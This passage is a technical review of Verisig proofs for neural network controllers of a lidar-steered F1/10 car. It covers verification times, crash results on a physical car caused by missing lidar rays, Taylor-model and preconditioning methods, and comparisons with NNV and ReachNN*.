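| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 853 | 8,094 | 2.75 | 90 |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 724 | 8,641 | 2.73 | 96 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 4,336 | 22,994 | 3.03 | 255 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 4,059 | 21,173 | 2.90 | 235 |
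| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 2,689 | 13,573 | 1.78 | 151 |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 | 0.2 cm, 98 of 100 slices | 634 | 11,915 | 2.10 | 324 |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 1 | not finished | – | – | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 61 | 1 | not finished | – | – | – | – |
| TD3 | 128 | 61 | 1 | not finished | – | – | – | – |

The two 21-ray networks that failed verification were both trained with DDPG. Ivanov and colleagues report no collision for either controller in the model, so these failures do not show that the controllers are unsafe there. On the physical car, both crashed in some runs.

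For the smaller 41-ray network, Verisig proved 98 of the 100 slices safe, covering 19.6 cm of the 20 cm strip. The researchers stopped verification of the other two after 24 hours. On this basis, they state that the tool can handle about 40 rays, less than 4% of a full scan.

The larger 41-ray network may have failed mainly because of the time limit. Among the TD3 networks with 64 neurons per layer, branches took about twice as long on average with 41 rays as with 21. If the same were true with 128 neurons per layer, an average slice with two branches would take about nine hours, close to the ten-hour limit. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single 41-ray network, but it suggests that a longer limit or a faster computer might have changed the result.

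Ivanov and colleagues expect exponential growth as the number of rays rises. The case for this rests mainly on the way branches multiply, since the table alone does not demonstrate it. The 41-ray network averaged 2.1 branches, fewer than any of the three 21-ray TD3 networks of the same size. However, its slices were narrower, which reduces branching, and the average appears to leave out the two slices that never finished.

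### What a proof cost and where the time went

The proof for the first TD3 network with 64 neurons per layer took the least computing time. Its forty slices took an average of 4,731 seconds each, or about 53 core-hours in total. The proof covered seven seconds of driving, so each second on the track took about 27,000 seconds of computing. The longest proof took 466 core-hours, and the ten complete proofs together took nearly 2,000. These figures exclude the failed attempts with wider slices for the networks that needed 0.2 cm slices.

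The slices are independent, so the elapsed time was much shorter than these totals. Ivanov and colleagues used a machine with 80 cores running at 1.2 GHz. Flow* could use only one core per slice, but the machine could process all forty slices at once.

They found that the network accounted for only about 10% of the total time and concluded that the rest of the system remained a major obstacle. In the 2019 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues had singled out the observation model as the harder part. The 10% figure fits the 21-ray networks with 64 neurons per layer, where the network's share was 8% to 12%, but with 128 neurons the share was 17% to 20%.

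The timings for the 41-ray network support the emphasis on the lidar. Verisig spent 634 seconds per slice on the network itself, about as much as for the three 21-ray TD3 networks of the same size. The rest of the computation took 11,281 seconds per slice, compared with an average of about 6,400 for those three, even though the slices were narrower. The network's share of the total time fell to 5%.

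The size of the network still affects verification time more than the network's share of that time suggests. For the 21-ray TD3 networks, doubling the neurons per layer increased the time spent on the network about fivefold and more than doubled the time spent on everything else, although the car and the hallway were the same. This may be because the combined hybrid system has to include the additional neuron variables even while the car is driving.

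### Which version of Verisig produced these times

By the end of 2020, two methods were called Verisig, and it is not certain which one produced the table. The 2020 study describes the original method and cites the paper that introduced it, but gives no version number. PRECISE (2019), the University of Pennsylvania research centre that released the tool, announced version 0.9 as the first public release in April 2019, six months before the study's preprint.

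The second method, published in the December 2020 journal article, approximates tanh directly with a Taylor polynomial and bounds the error with Taylor's theorem, whereas the original method solves a differential equation for each neuron. Ivanov and colleagues compare the two methods in the article on the racing car, using a 21-ray network with 64 neurons per layer and forty slices. Some slices took more than a day with the original method and less than an hour with the new one.

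A gain of that size is hard to reconcile with the table if the table's times come from the original method. The new method speeds up only the network's part of the computation, so for the total to fall from a day to an hour, that part must have taken nearly all the time under the original method. If it had taken only 10%, eliminating it entirely would have cut the total by no more than 10%. The small shares in the table are what one would expect from the new method.

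In the preprint, the time spent on the network for the first two TD3 networks with 128 neurons was only 197 and 355 seconds per slice. In the published version it is 4,336 and 4,059 seconds, while the times for the smaller TD3 networks are unchanged. The software, its settings or the networks themselves must therefore have changed for the larger cases between the two versions. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues later timed the earlier Verisig in *Verisig 2.0*, on a single 0.5 cm slice with a 64-neuron network. It took 52,021 seconds on a faster processor, six times the longest average for that size in the 2020 table. They cite the papers on both methods for this earlier tool, so it is unclear from this figure which one they ran.

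The times in the table probably come from an early form of the Taylor-polynomial method, although the study's text describes the original method. Both methods compute overapproximations, so the proofs are equally valid either way. But if the times do come from the newer method, the finding that the network takes up little of the computation time applies only to that method. With the original method, the network probably took the largest share.

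### Slice width as a sign of sensitivity

Ivanov and colleagues also use the slice width to compare the controllers. Abrupt steering spreads the computed set, so the slice must be narrower to keep the set away from the walls. A network that needs narrow slices is therefore likely to be more sensitive to its inputs.

TD3 clearly did better than DDPG by this measure. All six TD3 networks with 21 rays passed with 0.5 cm slices. Of the six DDPG networks, one passed with 0.5 cm slices, three needed 0.2 cm slices, and two failed even with 0.1 cm slices. Simulated runs were consistent with this. Ivanov and colleagues plotted them for two DDPG networks that had needed 0.2 cm slices and two TD3 networks that had passed with 0.5 cm slices. The DDPG cars' paths varied drastically with the starting position.

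The number of neurons was a poorer predictor of whether a proof would succeed. All three TD3 networks with 128 neurons per layer passed at the widest setting, while one DDPG network with half as many neurons failed at the narrowest. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a large, smooth network can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. Verification was still slow for the larger networks, taking hours per slice.

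Slice width is still a coarse measure. The researchers tried only three widths, and the width at which a proof succeeds also depends on Flow* settings such as the order of the Taylor models and the length of the time steps. Even a network whose steering isn't erratic may need narrow slices because a few rays happen to cross a corner just as the car takes a scan.

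## The verified controllers on the physical car

Ivanov and colleagues then ran all twelve 21-ray controllers on the physical car, including the two that Verisig had failed to verify. The test hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but it contained reflective surfaces, which can make a lidar miss a wall. The researchers therefore tested each controller with most of those surfaces covered (the covered hallway) and with the hallway left as it was (the uncovered hallway). Each controller made ten seven-second runs in each condition, for a total of 240 runs and 28 minutes of driving.

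A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, but the proofs also forbid the car to come within 0.3 m of one. Clement, Poks and Bartocci (2026), in *RoboRacer Arena*, measured 26.5 cm between the left and right wheels of a standard car, so a car driving parallel to a wall can come well inside the 0.3 m limit without touching anything. Some of the runs counted as safe may therefore have violated the property that Verisig had proved.

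### The lidar model on a parked car

Before the runs, Ivanov and colleagues checked the observation model with the car standing still at a known position and heading. They compared each ray from several scans with the model's prediction, and more than 90% of the non-reflected rays were within 5 cm. They think the larger errors probably came from their measurement of the car's heading.

That explanation is plausible because shallow rays are sensitive to the heading. For a car on the centre line, a heading error of one sixth of a degree causes a 5 cm error in the prediction for the ray 11.5 degrees to the left.

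The check supports the model's geometry but covers only part of what happens in a run. The 90% figure leaves out reflected rays, so it doesn't measure how often the lidar misses a wall. The car was also parked, so the check didn't test how motion affects a scan. The lidar on the car that Clement and colleagues measured made 39.9 scans a second, so a sweep through 270 degrees takes about 19 milliseconds. In that time, a car in the tightest turn of the 2020 model moves 4.5 cm and turns 1.5 degrees, but the model treats all the rays as simultaneous.

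### Results of the runs

The table shows the published results, together with the slice width at which each proof had succeeded.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Network | Slice width in the proof | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 3 | not verified | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
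| DDPG | 128 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 | 0.2 cm | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 3 | not verified | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
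| All | | | | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

In the covered hallway, 91% of the runs were safe, compared with 60% in the uncovered hallway, where every controller crashed at least once. Most of the drop came from the controllers trained with DDPG, whose safe runs fell from 54 out of 60 to 22. The TD3 controllers fell from 55 to 50. For five of the six TD3 controllers, the covers made almost no difference, with 46 safe runs out of 50 in the covered hallway and 45 in the uncovered one.

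The entry for the second TD3 network with 128 neurons is in doubt. The October 2019 preprint by Ivanov and colleagues gave it 9 safe runs out of 10 in the uncovered hallway, not 5, and Waite and colleagues, who later reused the recorded runs, also list it at 90%. With 9 safe runs, the TD3 total would be 54 of 60 and the gap between the two training algorithms a little wider. Waite and colleagues also describe all twelve controllers as verified, although the published study has proofs for only ten.

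### Did a proof predict safe driving?

In the covered hallway, the ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues conclude from these runs that the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance". But the unverified controllers did slightly better, so the runs show no correlation between having a proof and driving safely.

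Ten runs per controller are too few to measure safety precisely. For a controller with nine safe runs out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The differences among the controllers may also be due to chance. If all twelve had the same 91% chance of a safe run, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them would have seven or fewer safe runs, and seven was the worst score in the covered hallway. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller is safe in at least 99% of runs would take about 300 runs without a crash.

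A missing proof is also weak evidence against a controller, because Verisig's computed sets may simply have been too coarse.

The proofs rule out every crash, but the verified controllers still crashed in 10% of their covered runs. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to lidar faults that they could not completely eliminate, and they show a faulty scan that led to one crash. The covered runs do support a weaker claim, that controllers trained in this model mostly work in a hallway that resembles it.

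The uncovered hallway at first seems to offer better support for the idea that the proofs carry information about robustness. Controllers that had passed with the widest slices were safe in 74% of runs, compared with 40% for the rest:

| Slice width in the proof | DDPG | TD3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 2 of 10 | 50 of 60 | 52 of 70 |
| 0.2 cm | 12 of 30 | – | 12 of 30 |
| Not verified | 8 of 20 | – | 8 of 20 |

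However, six of the seven controllers in the top row are TD3 controllers. Among the DDPG controllers, the one that passed with 0.5 cm slices did worse than the average of the others. Of the two unverified controllers, one had 8 safe runs and the other had none. Knowing the slice width therefore adds nothing to what one could have guessed from the training algorithm.

The study's text makes the results look more consistent than they are because Ivanov and colleagues concentrate on the four controllers whose simulated runs they had plotted. They note that the two DDPG controllers in this group, which had needed narrow slices, also drove unsafely in the real world. In the uncovered hallway, those two had 0 and 4 safe runs, while the other two had 9 each. Three of the four DDPG controllers they did not plot break this pattern: one passed with wide slices but had only 2 safe runs, one needed narrow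 slices but had 8, and one had no proof but also had 8.

The difference between the training algorithms is better supported. Of the 36 possible pairs of one TD3 and one DDPG controller, the TD3 controller had more safe runs in 34. TD3 may produce smoother networks, and smoothness may help both with the proof and with bad scans. Slice width would then be a useful warning sign, but six networks per algorithm are too few to separate its effect from the other differences between the algorithms.

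### How a missing ray causes a crash

A lidar can measure a wall only if some of its light comes back. Ordinary walls and wood scatter a laser beam in many directions (diffuse reflection), so part of it returns to the sensor even when the beam arrives at an angle. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* (2024) explains that a mirror sends most of the beam off at the angle at which it arrived (specular reflection), and that glass also lets some of it through. The light may then hit something else and come back by the same route. The sensor can't detect the detour, so it reports an object behind the shiny surface.

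For example, if a ray meets a wall 0.75 m away at 45 degrees, the lidar should measure 1.06 m. If a metal panel on that wall deflects the ray to the opposite side of the hallway, 1.5 m across, the light travels 3.18 m before a surface scatters it. If no light returns, the lidar reports its maximum range, 5 m in the 2020 model. In either case the scan has a gap where there is a wall. Waite and colleagues name metallic surfaces as one cause of the gaps in the recorded scans, and note that some surfaces may deflect rays only at certain angles. A wall can therefore disappear from one scan and reappear in the next.

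In training, a long reading always meant open floor, apart from some added measurement noise. A missing ray on a side wall can therefore look like the opening of the next hallway, and the network then steers towards the wall. From the centre line, about half a second of full steering, or five or six commands, brings the car within 0.3 m of the side wall.

A missing ray on the end wall can cause the opposite mistake. At the start of a run the end wall is out of range, so the ray straight ahead reads 5 m, and the car should keep driving straight. If the same ray goes missing just before the corner, it again reads 5 m, and the network may turn too late. A car on the centre line that turns at full steering has to begin about 2.4 m from the end wall to come out in the middle of the next hallway. If it begins 45 cm later, it comes within 0.3 m of the end wall. At 2.4 m/s the car covers those 45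 cm in 0.19 seconds, so two late commands are enough to bring it that close.

It takes very few rays to do this because the network receives only 21, spaced so widely that no ray has close neighbors with similar readings to outweigh a false one. Consider the earlier example of a neuron that averages two rays, subtracts 3.5 and applies tanh. When both rays correctly read 3.76 m, its output is 0.25. If one goes missing and reads 5 m, the output rises to 0.71. The network also has no memory, so it cannot use the fact that there was a wall in that direction a tenth of a second earlier.

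### Five missing rays in simulation

To test this explanation, Ivanov and colleagues returned to the simulation and removed five rays at random around the turn, in imitation of a scan that had preceded a crash in the uncovered hallway. They did this for the four controllers whose runs they had plotted, all of which had proofs. Without missing rays, none of these controllers can crash in the model from any allowed start. With them, all four did:

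| Controller | Safe in simulation, five rays missing | Safe on the car, uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, network 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, network 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, network 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, network 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulated car has perfect tyres, no delay and exact readings on its other sixteen rays, so missing rays alone can make a verified controller crash. The simulated rates are also compatible with the physical ones. The largest mismatch is in the first row, where a controller with a true safe-run rate of 24% would have about a 6% chance of no safe runs in ten. The researchers chose the fault pattern after seeing the crash scans, and other patterns might have given different rates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

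Missing rays are easy to simulate, but when Ivanov and colleagues trained with them, the algorithms they had did not produce a robust controller. The measurement noise they already used in training shifts a reading slightly, whereas a missing ray can change it from 1 m to 5 m. The researchers suggested convolutional networks, or recurrent networks, which carry information from one scan to the next and could in effect predict where the wall should be.

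Training for small racing cars has improved a great deal since then. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), a controller trained only in simulation drove a physical F1TENTH car around a 17 m track. Its fastest lap was 0.286 seconds faster than an expert human driver's and 0.078 seconds faster than that of model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the car. In *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026), Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues trained a network that takes 512 lidar values, each the average of two neighbouring rays, instead of 21. It also receives the last four observations at once, which gives it a short memory of the kind Ivanov and colleagues had in mind. The network worked on physical cars without further training.

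Neither result shows whether such a controller would get through the uncovered hallway. Trumpp and colleagues simulated only Gaussian sensor noise, which usually shifts readings slightly, and not missing rays. More rays and a memory should help, but they would also make a proof much harder, since Verisig could handle only about 40 rays in 2020.

Another option is to add a second sensor. *GlassGuard* (2026) combines camera images with lidar to add missing glass walls to a robot's map. In nine building-scale scenes, it recovered up to 85% of the glass. The method also has to avoid adding false walls that block open floor.

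### What a crash refutes

Each of Verisig's ten complete proofs shows that the safety property holds if the car starts in the allowed strip and the car, walls and lidar behave as the equations describe. A crash within the seven seconds the proofs cover means that at least one of these assumptions was false or that the proof itself contains an error, such as one caused by a bug in Verisig or Flow*. The recorded scans contradict the observation model because they contain open space where the hallway has walls, so a proof error isn't needed to explain the crash.

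A proof is still useful after a crash because it narrows the search for the cause. When a verified controller crashes, its engineers can rule out the possibility that the network handles some allowed starting position badly even with perfect readings, so they need to look only for differences between the model and the world. When one of the two unverified controllers crashes, either explanation is possible.

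A car may get round the corner even when several assumptions are false, so the 109 safe runs in the covered hallway do not confirm the model in every detail.

### Which assumptions held

Nearly all the model's assumptions are false if taken literally, because no physical quantity is exact. An assumption's error matters only if it is large enough to cause a crash, and the evidence on this varies a lot between assumptions.

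The proofs assume that every lidar ray returns the correct distance to any wall within 5 m. This assumption failed in both hallways, and it is the only one that Ivanov and colleagues link to crashes. The assumption of a single, exactly known starting heading must also have failed, because nobody can place a car that precisely. The researchers suspected errors in their heading measurements even when the car was parked. An inexact starting heading probably caused few crashes, since the car has more than 6 m of straight hallway to correct itself, but the proofs do not cover it.

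As far as anyone checked, the walls were where the model puts them, and non-reflected rays were mostly accurate to 5 cm. But the proofs assume exact readings and do not show that the controllers tolerate errors of 5 cm. The 0.3 m safety margin also seems large enough for the car's body. On the car that Clement and colleagues measured, the front wheels are centred about 22 cm from the centre of mass, so a margin measured from that point covers them with some room to spare. If the margin is measured from the middle of the rear axle, which is 35 cm from the front wheels, it is too small for a car pointing straight at a wall.

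The runs did not separately test whether the tyres slid, whether the speed at a fixed throttle matched the model, how quickly the steering responded, or whether the car's movement during a scan mattered. The recordings offer little help because, according to Waite and colleagues, they contain only lidar scans, with no independent record of the car's position. Waite and colleagues later estimated the positions using the 2020 equations for the car and the lidar, so those estimates cannot independently test the equations.

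Measurements on other cars give some idea of what such a test might find. Clement and colleagues dragged their car sideways and estimated a friction coefficient of about 0.83. If the kinematic model is valid up to half the friction limit, as the rule states, it would hold up to 0.42 g, which is more than the 0.35 g required by the tightest turn in the 2020 model. However, the hallway floor may have been more slippery than their track.

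The 2020 model's axle spacing of 0.45 m is more puzzling, since Clement and colleagues measured only 0.3275 m on a standard car. If the 2020 car had the standard chassis, the fitted value may have compensated for something else, such as front wheels that turned less than commanded. Such a correction could work well at the speeds and steering angles used for the fit but less well at others.

### Speed and delay

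The model assumes that a new steering angle takes effect at the moment of the scan. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) treat this kind of assumption as a separate source of failure. They divide the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in its model and its physical behaviour, into three layers: the physics of the car, its sensing, and the execution of its software. Simulators often neglect the execution layer and use fixed computing times. On a physical car the delay varies, and Maghsoumi and Fallah argue that the worst delay often matters more than the average, because a single late command near the limit of grip can destabilise the car.

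In a hardware test from September 2026, computing and communication together caused a delay of about 50 milliseconds. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* describes the test, which used a safety filter, a neural network trained to estimate how close the car is to an unavoidable collision. The filter overrides an ordinary controller when the controller's command would bring the car too close. The researchers tested it on a Rosmaster R2, a different small car from the one in the 2020 study, on a track not used in training. A laptop did all the computing and sent commands to the car over WiFi.

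If a command takes effect 50 milliseconds late, a car moving at 2.4 m/s travels 12 cm in that time, and its heading changes by 4 degrees in a full-steering turn. A centred car can start its turn up to 45 cm late, so the 12 cm takes up more than a quarter of that margin. The delay on the 2020 car was probably shorter, because its computer was on board and the networks were tiny, but its front wheels also needed time to move. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) also used TD3 to train a controller that steers by lidar. It drove at up to 2 m/s in simulation, but they had to cut the limit to 1.5 m/s on the physical car because network latency delayed the steering.

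Delay may have contributed to some of the 2020 crashes, since a car that responds late has less room to recover from a bad scan. But delay is not needed to explain them, because the simulation with five missing rays produced similar crash rates without it.

The September 2026 test also had trouble with lidar at speed. The lidar scanned only seven times a second, and position estimates based on it drifted severely when the car drove faster. The researchers therefore mapped the track during a slow lap and then located the car with motion-capture cameras. The 2020 controllers do not estimate a position, so this drift cannot affect them, but the scans they use are almost as far apart in time. The Rosmaster travels up to 21 cm between scans at its top speed of 1.5 m/s, and the 2020 car travels up to 24 cm between the scans it uses.

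With the filter, the Rosmaster completed ten laps without a collision, averaging 1.07 m/s. Without it, the car collided three times in the first lap. The researchers attribute the filter's success partly to training against a simulated opponent that pushed the car sideways and weakened its steering and acceleration, which gave it a margin for delays and modelling errors. The 2020 proofs don't include such a margin. However, the filter is a trained network without a proof for every starting state, and the motion-capture cameras meant that missing rays were not a problem during the laps.

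A proof can also account for delay. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a simulated highway car with a neural network controller never collides with neighbouring cars, however long the trip, even when its reaction time and braking force vary.

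## Later Verisig versions, NNV and other tools on the same problem

The physical car crashed because the lidar model did not account for missing rays, and better proof software could not have fixed that. Faster software would still help, because including more rays, an uncertain starting heading or faulty readings would make the model more realistic but add to a computation that already took at least 53 core-hours per controller. Verisig's developers changed how it handles the neural network in December 2020 and again in 2021. Other groups have built their own tools for verifying neural network controllers, but most have not applied them to this car because of the lidar.

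### Neurons as polynomials

In the December 2020 version of Verisig, Ivanov and colleagues replaced each neuron's differential equation with a Taylor polynomial. Around a chosen point a, any smooth function f satisfies

f(z) = f(a) + f′(a)(z − a) + ½ f″(a)(z − a)² + R

If z is within a distance r of a, and the third derivative of f never exceeds K in size there, then by Taylor's theorem the error R is at most K r³ / 6.

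They work through an example with a single neuron. The system has two state variables, x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.5. Its only measurement, y, has the Taylor model

y = 2x₁² + 3x₂² − 0.4x₁x₂ + x₁, with remainder [−0.01, 0.01]

and the neuron computes σ(0.2y + 0.1), where σ is the sigmoid.

The program first needs to know how far the neuron's input can range. Adding up the ranges of the separate terms puts y between −0.03 and 0.884. The exact range is −0.01 to 0.86, but the crude one is quick to compute and safe to use. The weighted input z = 0.2y + 0.1 therefore lies between 0.094 and 0.2768, with its midpoint at 0.1854. Expanding the sigmoid around the midpoint gives

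σ(z) ≈ 0.5462 + 0.2479(z − 0.1854) − 0.0115(z − 0.1854)²

On this interval the sigmoid's third derivative is at most 0.124 in absolute value, and every z is within 0.0914 of the midpoint. The error is therefore at most 0.124 × 0.0914³ / 6, or about 0.000016. The program then substitutes the Taylor model of y into z, which gives another polynomial in x₁ and x₂ with a remainder, ready for the next layer. The program uses the crude range only to bound the error, so the output is still expressed in terms of the state variables.

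Most of the output's remainder comes from the measurement. The ±0.01 in y becomes ±0.002 in z and about ±0.0005 in the neuron's output, which is thirty times the polynomial's error. A higher-order polynomial would reduce only the smaller error.

The change cut the time for most slices of Mountain Car from more than ten minutes to about half a minute. In an adaptive cruise control problem, where a car must keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes, the time per slice fell from over nine hours to about 25 minutes. The speedup was smaller for the quadrotor, because its motion accounted for more of the computation.

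In the cruise control problem, uncertainty about a car's speed widened the computed sets much more than uncertainty about its position. The racing car's proofs let only the starting position vary, so allowing a range of starting speeds or headings might be harder than widening the strip of starting positions.

### Preconditioning and shrink wrapping

In 2021, Ivanov and colleagues released Verisig 2.0, which addresses the error carried from each layer to the next. This error grows partly because multiplying Taylor models requires an interval that contains every value of each polynomial. The intervals for several quantities together form a box, which fits poorly around a set that lies at an angle to the axes.

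The possible pairs of readings from the two lidar rays in the earlier example form such a set, because one ray lengthens as the other shortens. On a graph of one reading against the other, these pairs lie in a thin diagonal strip. The smallest upright box around the strip measures 0.68 m by 0.68 m and contains mostly pairs that cannot occur. A box turned by 45 degrees measures 0.96 m by 0.06 m, about an eighth of the area.

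Preconditioning makes this kind of turn in every layer of the network. The program writes the Taylor models of a layer's weighted sums as c + M + N plus a remainder I, where c holds the constant terms, M the linear terms and N the higher-order terms. It then splits M into a product QR, in which Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and R is a triangular matrix. With Qᵀ for the transpose of Q, which undoes the rotation, the whole expression becomes

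c + M + N + I = c + Q(R + QᵀN + QᵀI)

The program approximates each neuron's activation function in terms of Q alone, where a box fits well, and then puts the bracketed part back in. The linear terms indicate the direction of the turn well because the program's variables run from −1 to 1. Squares and higher powers of these variables never exceed them in magnitude, so the linear terms usually contribute most to the size of the box.

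When a remainder grows large anyway, shrink wrapping absorbs it into the polynomial part of the Taylor model. Suppose a quantity has the Taylor model 2 + 0.3s with remainder [−0.1, 0.1], where s runs from −1 to 1, so its values lie between 1.6 and 2.4. The program can replace this model with 2 + 0.4t, where t is a new variable that also runs from −1 to 1. The range is the same, but all the uncertainty is now in a term that can cancel. Subtracting the quantity from itself later then gives exactly zero, whereas the old model would give [−0.2, 0.2].

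The drawback is that t has no connection with s. If another quantity also depends on s, the program can no longer track how the two rise and fall together. Verisig 2.0 gives every quantity its own new variable, so wrapping too often would discard the information that makes Taylor models useful. The program therefore wraps only when the remainder is larger than one millionth and makes up more than 1% of the total range. Wrapping the car's position and heading doesn't break the connection between the lidar rays, because the program calculates all the rays afresh from the same position and heading at the next scan.

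### The 2021 comparison

Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig 2.0 with the older Verisig and two tools from other groups, ReachNN* and NNV. They ran the tools on the same machine, using ten problems with 17 controllers in total. The table gives five results. "Unknown" means the tool could not prove the property because its computed sets were too large.

| Problem and network | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, one core | Older Verisig | ReachNN* | NNV |
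|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1/10, two layers of 64, tanh | 3,411 s | 3,654 s | 52,021 s | N/A | N/A |
| Mountain Car, two layers of 16, sigmoid | 48 s | 52 s | 33 s | N/A | N/A |
| Mountain Car, two layers of 200, sigmoid | 1,241 s | 4,311 s | unknown | N/A | N/A |
| Cruise control, three layers of 20, tanh | 529 s | 1,512 s | unknown | crashed | unknown |
| Tora (a cart with a rotating weight), three layers of 20, sigmoid | 50 s | 83 s | 136 s | 13,402 s | unknown |

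The F1/10 row covers only cars that start within 0.25 cm of the centre line, a single 0.5 cm slice that makes up one fortieth of the strip. Multiplying the time by forty would not reliably estimate the time for the whole strip, because Ivanov and colleagues found in 2020 that the lidar model makes some slices take far longer than others.

On one core, Verisig 2.0 finished the slice 14 times as fast as the older version. Ivanov and colleagues say the older version also passes Taylor models through the network, which suggests that it is the December 2020 method. If so, the speedup comes from preconditioning, shrink wrapping and the new implementation.

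Verisig 2.0 can process the neurons of a layer in parallel. Using forty cores this way cut the time for the larger Mountain Car network by 71%, but the time for the racing car by only 7%. Computations for the lidar and the car's motion evidently took up most of the hour, so speeding up the network's part further would save little time on this problem.

The "N/A" entries mean that the researchers did not test ReachNN* or NNV on the racing car, because neither tool could represent a hybrid model.

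ReachNN* evaluates the network at many sample points and fits a polynomial to the results. This works for any activation function, but the number of samples grows quickly with the number of inputs. For 21 rays, a grid with only two points per ray would need over two million samples, so ReachNN* would probably struggle with the lidar even if it could switch equations. Its running time on Tora, whose network has four inputs, also suggests this.

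NNV proved none of the 13 properties that the researchers could test it on. The test did not suit NNV because every network used tanh or sigmoid activation functions, and NNV works best with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

### How NNV works

NNV is a MATLAB program from Vanderbilt University. It represents sets mainly as star sets, each of which consists of a centre, a list of vectors, and linear inequalities that limit how much of each vector one may add to the centre.

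In the earlier example of the two lidar rays, if we leave out the remainders, the star's centre is (3.76, 3.76), its only vector is (0.32, −0.32), and the inequalities allow any multiple of the vector from −1 to 1. A neuron that averages the rays and subtracts 3.5 turns the centre into 0.26 and the vector into zero. The two changes therefore cancel in the star set, as they do in the Taylor model.

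Star sets represent the results of weighted sums exactly. At a ReLU, a star that contains both positive and negative inputs splits into two. The result is still exact, but the number of stars can double with every neuron. NNV can avoid splitting by enclosing both parts in one larger star, and it has to use an enclosure for curved functions such as tanh.

At each control step, NNV computes the network's possible outputs as star sets and passes them to CORA, a reachability program from the Technical University of Munich, which computes where the machine can be at the next step. According to *NNV* (2020), the paper that presents the tool, the analysis can be exact for ReLU networks that control machines with linear equations. It overapproximates for nonlinear machines.

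Converting one kind of set to another at every step adds further error. In their December 2020 comparison, Ivanov and colleagues found that NNV's computed sets for the cruise control problem ended up two to three times as large as Verisig's, and they think this error is probably why. Verisig took 50% to 100% longer per slice, but the researchers found no settings that made NNV's sets much smaller.

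A lidar makes it harder to treat the network and the machine separately. In the cruise control problem, the network's inputs are constants, a speed, and differences between the two cars' positions and speeds, which a star set can represent exactly. A lidar reading is a distance divided by a cosine, so a star set can only enclose the set of possible readings.

Branches add to the difficulty. When a ray could hit either of two walls, the tool has to split the set of car states along a curved boundary, because the direction to the corner changes with the car's position. The car's equations of motion never switch, but a tool that allows only one set of equations for the machine cannot represent the switches in the sensor.

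### NNV after 2021

Tran and Xiang report in their survey that the star set method had been used to verify emergency braking and cruise control systems with networks of 50 to 200 neurons. They add that the verification methods of the time could not handle systems with perception components, which interpret sensor data. The lidar-steered car was arguably a small exception, since its network both interprets the lidar data and steers.

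Much of the later work on NNV has addressed other problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a report on a contest for verifying networks in isolation, the NNV team lists weight perturbations, graph networks, video and fairness as the subjects of its latest version. *NNV 3.0 Summary*, by VeriVITAL, the Vanderbilt group behind the tool, adds power grids and malware detection, but no subject in either list involves a sensor that switches equations.

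Other research at Vanderbilt has used F1/10 cars. Musau's doctoral thesis, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2022), covers the transfer of trained controllers from simulation to the car, predictive control, and onboard reachability checks. These checks predict the car's motion while it drives and do not prove anything about the network in advance. The recent reports of the competition for closed-loop systems do not include an NNV verification of the 2020 car, though someone may have done one.

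### The verification competition

That competition is ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their tools on a shared set of problems. An organiser posting as ttj proposed Ivanov's lidar-steered car for the 2020 round in the forum thread *2020 Benchmark Proposal*. The simplest version had 21 lidar rays and a seven-second run, as in the 2020 study.

Stanley Bak asked for ReLU networks, a plant model without switches, and network files in the standard ONNX format, so that more tools could handle the problem. Ivanov replied that his group could train ReLU controllers and convert the files to several formats, though not yet to ONNX. The model of the car's motion already had no switches, but the lidar model would "always be hybrid by definition". One could drop the lidar and give the network the car's state directly, but that would remove the main difficulty.

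The organiser then suggested leaving the problem out that year, but called it a good candidate for the future. Other tools would have needed code changes to support it, and the organiser doubted that any tool except Verisig could analyse it.

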